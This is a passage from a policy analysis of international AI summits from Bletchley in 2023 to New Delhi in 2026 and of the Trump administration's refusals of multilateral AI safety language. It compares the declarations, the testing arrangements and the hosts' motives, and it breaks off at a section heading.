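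China had accepted its invitation to the summit by 26 October, but Sunak admitted that he could not be completely sure it would attend. The United States had recently tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and Xi Jinping had launched his own Global AI Governance Initiative the day after. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late. It also noted that several G7 leaders would miss the summit, which made China's presence more valuable to Britain. According to Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Sunak presumably needed American consent to invite China, but there is no public record of how he got it.

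The organisers dealt with the problem by dividing the programme. Chinese officials took full part on 1 November. On 2 November, Sunak chaired a session on security and the testing of AI models for like-minded governments and companies, without China. In parallel, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all the countries, including one from China. Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin had reported that Britain would not invite the Chinese to the second day at all. Clifford told the committee that the two sessions had always been the plan and that there had been no disagreement with China about testing. He said the sessions were separate because Western AI companies had no customers in China and Chinese ones had none abroad, so each side's governments had to deal with their own firms. He also said that the testing would be intrusive and that Britain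 had no broad security cooperation with Beijing, which would probably have been reason enough on its own.

China endorsed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak recalled that some people had opposed inviting China and others had doubted that it would ever agree, and he said both groups were wrong. He was right about the doubters, but the declaration doesn't settle the argument with Truss, because it contained almost no commitments that China could break. Its value was that China and the United States endorsed the same description of the danger in a month when they were openly at odds over chips.

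### What the summit produced

In the declaration, governments warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They mentioned misuse, failures of human control, and the particular risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. This is the declaration's strongest safety language (wording that names severe AI risks or commits signatories to reduce them), but it is milder than Sunak's own. A week earlier, he had quoted with approval a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration does not mention extinction. It also covers bias, privacy, disinformation and the needs of developing countries, which probably made it easier for 28 governments with different worries to endorse.

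The testing arrangement had fewer parties but more content. The EU took part, along with ten governments: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten names for the companies, with separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind, which explains why Clifford spoke of nine companies. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French start-up that favoured publishing its models openly, and Elon Musk's xAI.

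Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in the staff and science for this, develop common methods and share results where they safely could. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Clifford gave two reasons for not leaving testing to the companies. They lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological or cyber threats, and they would come under growing pressure to cut testing short. OpenAI had been able to spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time.

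Sunak called this a landmark agreement. Six days later, Clifford conceded to MPs that the companies could in theory walk away from it the next day. The British testers asked only for access in the form the public would get, so they would test a chatbot as a chatbot, and would test a full model only if anybody could download it. Detailed contracts with the three companies that had promised access in the summer were still under negotiation when the summit ended.

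Sunak modelled the scientific report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. His science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing. Each participating country would nominate an expert to advise him. The report would summarise existing research and make no recommendations, which made it easier for governments with different policies to support. The government already knew Bengio through the advisory board of its Foundation Model Taskforce. This testing team, set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute.

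Participants also discussed stronger measures but deferred them to later summits. According to the UK government, several suggested turning the voluntary commitments into law. Another suggestion was that developers might in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Others wanted governments to test models during training.

The products differed greatly in how much they depended on other states:

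| Product | What Britain could do alone | What it needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Draft a text and choose whom to invite | Endorsement by 27 other countries and the EU |
| Scientific report | Appoint the chair and provide the secretariat | Experts from other countries, and their governments' support |
| Testing arrangement | Hire testers and develop tests | Access from the companies; cooperation by other governments |
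| AI Safety Institute | Create it and pay for it | Nothing to exist, but access from companies to be useful |
| Further summits | Propose them | South Korea and France as hosts |

Sunak could have set up the institute and commissioned Bengio's report without holding a summit. The summit gave both an international audience and led other governments to choose advisers for the report, which made it harder to dismiss as a British document. Only the declaration and the later summits needed other states to take part, and they placed the fewest demands on anyone.

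The United States did much more than it had to in order to take part. It published a long executive order on AI just before the summit, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced an American safety institute while she was in London for it. Some British commentators thought the United States had upstaged its host, while Martin argued that the summit's date had forced the United States to act. Both readings are possible, but the order covered far more than safety, and it seems unlikely that officials wrote it mainly for Sunak's summit. The timing of the announcements is easier to attribute to him than their content.

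### Sunak's motives

Of Putnam's three reasons for negotiating, a wish for outside help in a domestic fight explains the summit least. Sunak was not looking for foreign pressure to push an AI law through Parliament. He said in his Royal Society speech that Britain should not rush to regulate, and the government left an AI bill out of the King's Speech on 7 November, although the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended one. Officials told the committee that existing regulators had not yet shown they lacked powers. If anything, the summit made it easier for the government to be seen acting on AI without legislating.

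Sunak had more to gain politically. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) that, with perhaps less than a year left in office, Sunak might see AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from more ordinary problems. Sunak also expected leadership in safe AI to bring jobs and investment, and he had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. The summit announcement included news that Palantir, an American software company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI.

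Brexit gave Sunak another reason to host the summit. In June the government presented leaving the EU as an advantage because Britain could act faster on a changing technology. A summit attended by the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission was useful evidence for that claim. But Gill noted that although Britain could offer a more flexible alternative to EU rules, the alternative would have less influence because Britain was outside the EU's market.

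But none of this would have won many votes, and Gill, who had himself raised the less flattering explanations, concluded that Sunak should be taken at his word when he said the issue mattered. The conduct of the summit supports this conclusion. A prime minister who only wanted good news would probably not have talked about human extinction or clashed with his own party over China. Gill also observed that Sunak was comfortable with the subject. In the model above, the reward for signing was small, so Sunak's main motive was probably his own preference for an agreement. His wish for a legacy doesn't contradict this. Politicians tend to seek a legacy in subjects they care about. The wish for a legacy fits poorly in Putnam's list, because the benefit comes after the leader has left office.

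### The critics and their answers

Many objections concerned the summit's choice of problem. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to the harm AI was already doing. The organisers disputed this. They had included discussions of bias and social harm, and Clifford described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user appeared to be working class. But he acknowledged that the emphasis was still on catastrophic risk. A summit on every problem with AI would have been much harder to arrange in five months.

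Only about 150 people attended the summit, and some civil society groups and Labour, the main opposition party, felt left out, according to PoliticsHome. Labour's complaint mattered because an election was due within about a year, and a successor who had helped to prepare the summit might have had more reason to continue its work. Poorer countries had a different complaint. Delegates repeatedly raised the concentration of the technology in a few companies, and Martin warned that governments such as those of Nigeria, Brazil and India would not simply follow what looked like an Anglo-American discussion.

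Sunak's closeness to the industry was harder to defend. He had said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought he was content to let them keep doing so. Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that the summit had placed the burden on a few very large firms and spared small ones. His answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the large firms had volunteered for that burden and could drop it.

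Sunak then weakened his own case and strengthened critics' suspicions of vanity by interviewing Elon Musk in public on the evening of 2 November. Musk's company xAI had joined the testing arrangement that day, and the interview went out on Musk's social network. Sunak did not challenge Musk's predictions about the end of work, and asked him whether inviting China had been right. Gill found the conversation oddly deferential, and Martin, who otherwise admired the summit, called the interview silly.

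Gill and Martin both viewed the summit as a whole favourably. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), Gill judged that two weeks earlier the results would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, though he doubted that voters would notice and thought that British influence might already have peaked. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin mainly argued that Britain had not competed with other countries to host, so the alternative to this summit was no summit. He conceded that the texts were thin and thought that "conference" would have been a more accurate word. Martin was not a detached judge, since he had attended the first day and worked at the Oxford school where Black was a fellow. His argument that there was no alternative still seems right for late 2023, but it is weaker over a longer period, since another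 government might well have called a similar meeting after more powerful models appeared.

### What is left in 2026

Before the summit, Gill said the gamble would have paid off if, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat, modelled on the IPCC, that set the global agenda. Three years on, Sunak's plan has partly worked. Bengio's group published full editions of its report, as the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025 and February 2026, with a secretariat in Britain. But the report informs governments without directing them, and Britain does not set the agenda of the summits.

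The institute has lasted too. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it still tests some leading models before release. The testing arrangement survives mostly in this form, through agreements between individual companies and governments. The declaration remains on the British government's website and nobody has formally withdrawn from it, though a government would gain little by doing so. The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, where other leaders decided their purpose. On the whole, the products that Britain could fund and staff itself have stayed closest to their original purpose.

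### Kishida's easier route

Fumio Kishida, the Japanese prime minister, also sought an agreement on AI in 2023, but his task was much simpler than Sunak's. Japan chaired the G7 that year, so he had the right to host, a scheduled summit and a fixed list of members, whose sherpas already worked together. The leaders started the Hiroshima AI process at their summit in May and endorsed its results on 30 October, two days before Bletchley.

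The G7 principles and code of conduct were voluntary, like everything agreed at Bletchley, but they dealt more directly with what developers should do. The G7 members and the EU could presumably agree on specific guidance more easily than 28 countries that included China and Saudi Arabia. At Bletchley, the UK government recorded an expectation that the principles and code would serve as a baseline for leading developers, so the two efforts supported each other more than they competed.

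Kishida could not get a Chinese signature through the G7. He could invite more countries to support a text that the members had already written, and he launched a "friends group" for that purpose in May 2024, but governments that joined this way had no part in the drafting. Sunak divided his programme between the two approaches, using a new, broad meeting for the declaration and falling back on what Clifford called a "G7-plus-plus" group for the testing arrangement. The G7 chair passed routinely to Italy in January 2024, whereas Sunak's summit series could continue only because South Korea and France had volunteered.

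## Changing the agenda as host: Macron in Paris and Modi in New Delhi

Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that later hosts would decide whether their summits were about safety. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, moved the agenda away from safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which he co-chaired with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Modi moved it further away at his own AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi declaration did not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and about three times as many governments endorsed it as had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

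### What a host controls

A host needs other governments' consent for the joint text but for little else. The host's leader can choose the title, the working groups, the envoy who runs the preparations and the co-chair, and can make any separate announcements the country likes. The host also normally writes the first draft, which is a significant advantage because the host can leave a subject out by not mentioning it. A government that wants to add the subject then has to raise it, find allies and persuade everybody else. Few leaders had much reason to do this for frontier AI.

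Macron replaced "Safety" in the summit's title with "Action", by which CSIS thought he meant adopting AI. South Korea had already dropped "Safety" from the name of its May 2024 summit but still obtained new promises on severe risks. The bigger change in Paris was in the working groups. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, became part of the trust theme. A steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised the French, and more than 800 people joined groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, so other governments had plenty of chances to object.

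Macron's envoy was Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the commission on AI that reported to him in March 2024. Shortly before the summit, she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Delegates heard much the same in the opening address, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. By appointing an envoy with these views, a leader can shape a summit's outcome without giving instructions about wording. The remark was Bouverot's, but it is fair to treat the agenda as Macron's, since he chose her and endorsed the result.

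Sharing the chair with Modi helped Macron to present the summit as more than a European or Western event. It also gave India a part in the preparations. The Indian official Abhishek Singh and the French official Henri Verdier led the working group on governance. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months, according to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Indian officials therefore already knew the process and the people when India became the next host.

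### What Macron wanted

In the speech that closed the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron told an audience full of investors that they had to "choose Europe and France for AI" and that this was "exactly what this summit is about". He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and enough nuclear power to have exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He promised to approve projects the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge.

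Macron also urged European companies to buy European technology, and mentioned that Peugeot and Citroën had just reached an agreement with Mistral. He wanted the EU to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". He promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, but he left regulation to the leaders' meeting the next day and did not mention dangerous capabilities.

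The largest announcement was €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years. In a television interview, Macron compared it to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, and said the ratio was the same. That is roughly right per head, since France has about a fifth of the American population. But Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* reported that €20 billion would come from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. These two foreign sources could provide nearly two-thirds of the money, which is somewhat at odds with the appeal to buy European. None of this needed a vote in parliament, which helped Macron because he had no majority there.

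Macron's priorities in Paris dated back to at least 2023. In November of that year, the month of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and favoured codes of conduct instead. In December, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating technologies it would no longer produce or invent. Yet France and Mistral had both joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, so he seems not to have objected to voluntary testing. He seems to have cared far more about whether Europe would have its own AI companies.

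This fits Putnam's second motive for negotiating, getting outside help with a fight at home, if "home" includes Brussels. Macron called the summit "a wake-up call for our European strategy". The day after his speech, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape, and within hours the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. The Commission was already worried about competitiveness, so Macron was not solely responsible, but a summit about catastrophic risk would have been a poor place to argue for fewer rules.

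### The Paris statement and the Bletchley declaration

The two texts are both short and non-binding, so they are easy to compare.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Potential for "catastrophic" harm from misuse or failures of control; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | No mention; the only risks that governments promise to address are those to "information integrity" |
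| Testing | Frontier developers have a strong responsibility to test for safety; governments will work on evaluation metrics, testing tools and their own expertise | No mention |
| Transparency | Developers should be open about how they measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities | Governments will "continue the work on AI transparency" |
| Research | Support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Observatories on AI's energy use and its effects on jobs; renewed support for a planned UN scientific panel |
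| Follow-up | A meeting in 2024 and further "AI Safety Summits" | Governments "note" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, and look forward to four other conferences |

The Paris signatories called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", listed safety among the questions for global reflection, and praised the two earlier summits. But none of the statement's commitments required a government to examine a frontier model.

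Omitting follow-up on earlier commitments is harder to defend than adding new subjects, because other governments had already agreed to do more. At Seoul they had agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Transformer pointed out that the Paris draft did not mention thresholds or any plan for developing them. Sixteen companies had also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris meeting, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Many had done so, according to CSIS, but none presented its framework at the event. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back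 room.

Hersey saw an early draft in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. In the final text they only "note" these commitments. The drafters also removed a mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. The monitoring pledge was already missing from the 30 January draft that Transformer printed, and the text changed very little after that. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a 7 February version in which governments had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which was the task of Singh and Verdier's group. In the final version they only "take notes" of discussions held elsewhere. Officials had therefore almost finished the text before leaders arrived.

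There is no public record of who asked for the monitoring pledge to be removed. Macron's own priorities, or those of the officials he had chosen, seem the likelier explanation, though the French may have softened the text in the hope of an American signature after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. They kept "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the title, along with references to gender equality and the UN's development goals, although Transformer had already warned that this vocabulary might put the Americans off. Drafters who were mainly trying to please Trump would presumably have cut those terms first.

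The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. The US disliked its emphasis on inclusivity and multilateralism, according to CSIS, while the UK wanted more on global governance and national security. The Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. CSIS put the total at 61 and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* at 64, so a few governments may have joined late.

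### Whether Macron spoiled the process or saved it

Many in the AI safety community thought Macron had wasted the progress made at earlier summits. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Others argued that the series had needed to change. An article republished by eTrade for all, a development partnership, called Paris a success that had rebalanced the debate towards innovation and the public good. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* noted that France had presented the meeting as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences, which are open to nearly everyone.

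*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by the research group GovAI, had already set out both possibilities and a way to choose between them. It gave the host three objectives: secure a future for the summit series, re-engage the United States and China, and uphold accountability.

Macron did well at keeping the series of summits going. The signatories had not mentioned another summit in their statement, and some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more. But India agreed to host the next one, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have since agreed to host later ones. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. Macron had mixed results with the great powers. China, which had not endorsed the Seoul declaration, signed the Paris one, but the American vice-president, JD Vance,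 attended without signing. The summit failed on accountability, given what had happened to the pledges from Seoul.

Membership also widened. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian list of signatories, 36 had not been at Bletchley, and the number of African countries rose from three to seven. But six of the 28 Bletchley countries were missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

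Broadening the agenda did not necessarily require Macron to remove severe risk. Defenders of the summit could argue that a broader membership required a broader agenda, and Bletchley's critics in poorer countries had asked for one. But China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and all seven signed in Paris. They were among 22 of the 58 countries that had accepted stronger wording fifteen months earlier. The newcomers might have resisted a paragraph repeating that wording, but there is no evidence in the record that they did, and New Zealand had chosen to join the Bletchley declaration late.

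Judged by his effect, Macron was probably a spoiler in a limited sense. If the host had been willing to include whatever the guests would accept, governments would most likely have kept some language on severe risk and some monitoring of earlier promises. Such a host would probably not have won over the Trump administration, and the text would still have been voluntary. The part of the process that Macron spoiled was modest, but it had been the most specific. He also did more than anyone else to keep the summits going, though no one has shown that he had to give up that part to do so.

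### Modi's summit in New Delhi

Modi had taken a somewhat different position from Macron in Paris. He called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks and uphold shared values, The Wire reported, and also for open-source systems, unbiased data and technology that ordinary people could use. When he became host, he put access first. The summit's slogan was "AI for All", and the word "Impact" in its title signalled a focus on what AI did for people in practice, above all in the poorer countries of the Global South. No country in that group had hosted an earlier summit in the series.

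Modi also wanted to show India as a major AI power. Over 300,000 people registered, more than 20 heads of government came, and the organisers ran over 500 sessions, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said the summit's openness was deliberate. Modi's government also set a Guinness World Record by persuading 250,946 people to take a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). As in Paris, the investment was the most tangible result. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion, together roughly twice the French figure. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants from the Washington think tank Brookings, described the event as "more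 of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

India organised the agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. One touched on safety, though under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". In that section of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026), governments agree that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important and recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", but do not mention misuse, loss of control or the testing of frontier models.

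Modi also gave up some of his own language. His officials had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tools and benchmarks, which was renamed the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. Inclusivity was a central theme of Modi's address, but the word does not appear in the declaration. DGA Group attributed such changes to external pressure but did not name the country responsible.

Whoever pressed for the changes did so early. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, already has the new name and almost all of the final wording. India nevertheless published the declaration late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than Fortune (2026) and others had expected. Since the text had barely changed, the Indians presumably spent the extra time collecting signatures. India's technology minister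 had predicted at least 70 endorsements, according to TIME, and the first published total comfortably exceeded that.

### How the United States came to endorse it

The Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris, without softening its general position. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation and called for countries to firmly reject attempts at global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

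The wording of the New Delhi text allowed him to do both. The Paris signatories had backed "coordination in international governance" and a UN dialogue on the subject. The New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations or use the words "governance", "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" or "human rights". In it, governments promise to respect "national sovereignty". Kratsios had little reason to object to that phrase, since he was offering American technology as a route to "real AI sovereignty". The initiatives were also voluntary, and Brookings suggested that Washington might be open to this kind of cooperation even while it opposed binding rules and new international bodies.

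The United States probably had reasons to sign beyond the less strict text. The summit gave Kratsios a large audience for a new programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, and on the sidelines India signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on AI supply chains. An American refusal would have embarrassed a host that was giving Washington much of what it wanted. In the model used earlier, the reward for signing had increased and the text had become less strict, and either change might have been enough.

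India's drafting also let governments support the declaration while ignoring parts of it. Because endorsers only "take note" of most initiatives, the EU could sign while reportedly withholding support for some that it thought duplicated the UN's work. Iran and Israel both endorsed the text, as did Russia and Ukraine. China did too, although it sent few people. Six Bletchley countries were absent from the Canadian list for Paris, and all of them except Turkey are on the embassy's list of 89 endorsers for New Delhi. That list does not include South Africa or Nigeria, which had signed in Paris, so Modi's focus on the Global South did not bring in every large country he was trying to reach.

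### Breadth of signature and strength of content

From Bletchley to Paris to New Delhi, the list of endorsers grew each time, while the commitments on severe risk shrank to nothing. A host may have to weaken a text to win more signatures, and New Delhi fits that explanation well.

Macron's officials removed almost everything demanding about frontier AI from the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both signed a stronger text at Bletchley, still refused to sign. The problem was partly the number of subjects. The statement covered jobs, energy, market concentration, culture and development, and each subject that attracted some countries gave others something to dislike. Governments' objections also change over time. The Bletchley declaration had also called for inclusive AI and sustainable development, and Biden's government endorsed it without difficulty.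 A vague text therefore wins broad support only if it also avoids whatever the most reluctant leaders object to at the time.

India got both China and the United States to endorse the New Delhi text by making nearly everything in it optional, so their endorsements were little evidence of their views. At Bletchley, the two countries had at least accepted the same warning. In New Delhi, the most anyone could infer was that neither objected to sharing AI's benefits or wanted to offend Modi.

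A long list of signatories still has some value. Switzerland will start preparing for the 2027 Geneva summit with the United States taking part, along with dozens of governments that were absent from Bletchley. But more specific promises have tended to come from smaller groups, such as the members of the Bletchley testing arrangement or the companies at Seoul. The same was true in New Delhi, where developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI at work and to extend safety testing to more languages. These promises were also voluntary, and much narrower than those made at Seoul, but outsiders can check whether the data are published. By contrast, the Trusted AI Commons, the nearest thing to a safety measure in the declaration, had not launched publicly by the end of the summit.

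## Refusing: the Trump administration and multilateral safety language

Macron and Modi could leave safety language out of the first draft. Donald Trump's government has usually had to respond to other people's drafts, so its objections have been more visible. They have ranged from not signing to disputing a single word. Trump made some of these refusals himself and left others to officials.

| Date | Refusal | Who acted | Trump's own part |
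|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | No signature in Paris | Vance | Let the decision stand |
| September 2025 | Speech to the UN Security Council | Michael Kratsios, his science adviser | Officials later called it his policy |
| 2026 | Narrower agenda for the G20 | American negotiators | None on record |
| 22 September 2026 | Speech to the UN General Assembly | Trump | His own words |
| October 2026 | Request for "super intelligence" in an IMF text | Treasury officials | Ordered the term for American agencies and hoped others would follow |
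| 19 November 2026 | Speech at the APEC summit in Shenzhen | Trump | His own words |

### How the administration refused

In Paris the French had already removed most of the safety language, and the United States refused mainly over inclusivity and multilateralism. The new administration had by then rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety checks, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, as New India Abroad recalled a year later, and said the United States planned to remain the leader in AI.

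A speech rejecting a principle does not block an agreement by itself, but drafters can learn from it which proposals are not worth making. Kratsios gave such a speech at the Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, he thanked Yoshua Bengio, who had just briefed the Council, and then listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that he said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A month later, American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that controlling AI through the UN was "counterproductive". They described the rejection as "the President's clearly stated policy" in the United States'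 *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

Trump himself made the same argument at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He also mocked people who warned that AI could "kill us all", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reported. On 19 November he repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that Xi chaired in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

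The General Assembly speech also began a campaign to rename the technology. Trump complained that the word "artificial" made it "sound fake" and hoped that the world's documents would change along with American ones. "Let's see if I have any power," he added, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't." A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term "in any applicable setting", according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order does not bind anyone outside government, but on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who used the old term "THE ENEMY", as recorded in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

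The International Monetary and Financial Committee, which steers the IMF, met in Bangkok the following week. Erin Browne, a senior US Treasury official, told Reuters that Washington was negotiating with other IMF members to use "super intelligence" in the committee's statement. She would not say whether the United States would block a text without it. A single unnamed source said that American officials had suggested in meetings that they would insist on the term, according to CNA's *US Treasury pushes global partners to rename AI as 'super intelligence'*.

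The renaming could also make later negotiations harder. Many people who want international limits use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than any human. For now, Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already had, which covers ordinary software. If American officials applied this definition to a treaty pausing superintelligence, the treaty would appear to pause the whole industry. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact.

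As chair of the G20 in 2026, the United States could also refuse subjects before anyone had drafted a text on them. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quoted two unnamed delegates on a negotiators' meeting in Washington that summer. They said the Americans had pressed to remove wording on poverty, energy transition and gender, and to limit the agenda to immigration, crime, terrorism, investment and "fair trade". Their account shows how the United States acted as chair, but neither delegate mentioned its position on AI.

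The administration later left the heads of the IMF and the World Bank off the guest list for the Miami summit, planned for 14 and 15 December, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Insider (2026). The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, had called for AI safeguards in October. But an American official had said a year earlier that the G20 had too many participants, so the exclusion may have had nothing to do with AI.

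### What one refusal can stop

The effect of a refusal depends largely on the forum's rules. Suppose nine governments would accept a text of strictness 6, on the scale from 0 to 10 used earlier, and a tenth would accept nothing above 2. In an open declaration like the one in Paris, the nine can publish their text at 6 without the tenth. If every member has to agree, the tenth government's limit applies to all of them, and the text can't go above 2.

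A lone refusal is even weaker in bodies that decide by majority vote. The General Assembly can outvote any member, and it opened its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance the day after Kratsios's first speech. But in the Security Council, the United States is one of five members that can veto a resolution.

Consensus lets a government block wording but not impose its own, so in Bangkok the United States could refuse "artificial intelligence" and any other member could refuse "super intelligence". The final statement referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and did not mention artificial intelligence. The committee's Saudi chair said that all members had agreed on the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said that he would keep using "artificial intelligence",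 according to Financial Express' *IMF urges India, US, and China to build guardrails*.

The other members lost a familiar term but kept the substance. The Sun Malaysia's *IMF steering committee warns of trade tensions and AI risks* reported that they called for closer surveillance of systemic risks from AI in October 2025. A year later they warned that the uncertain impact of these technologies "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities". Members probably wanted a statement and settled on the only wording nobody would block. Arab News' *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power* (2026) treats the new phrase as a deliberate opening for regulation, which seems a lot to read into a compromise.

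A blocker is strongest when the others have no alternative to an agreement. In Bangkok, the chair could have issued his own summary of members' views if the talks had failed. This would have carried less weight than an agreed text, but it would have been better than nothing, so the Americans could not extract much by threatening to withhold consent. The G20 also works by consensus, so when Britain takes over as chair in 2027, the United States will lose control of the agenda but will still be able to block the final text.

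### A text without the United States

American companies develop most of the leading models, so an agreement without the United States leaves out much of what it is meant to cover. How much this matters depends on what the signatories promise. A joint statement by other governments that they fear catastrophic harm still has some value. Those governments can also test American models, as Britain does, but only if the companies cooperate.

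The absence of the United States does the most damage to agreements that limit AI development. If four-fifths of the most capable models came from the United States, a limit that every other government kept perfectly would cover only the remaining fifth. The signatories would also be holding back their own companies while American ones carried on. Governments that foresee this have a reason to propose weaker limits.

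After the UN meetings of September 2025, Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters, even though an American company could well be involved in such a disaster. The absence of the United States can also keep other countries from joining international efforts. The former British minister Darren Jones thought this was partly why Britain had not joined a Norwegian and Finnish initiative on global rules, since British testers depend on access to American models.

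### The administration's case

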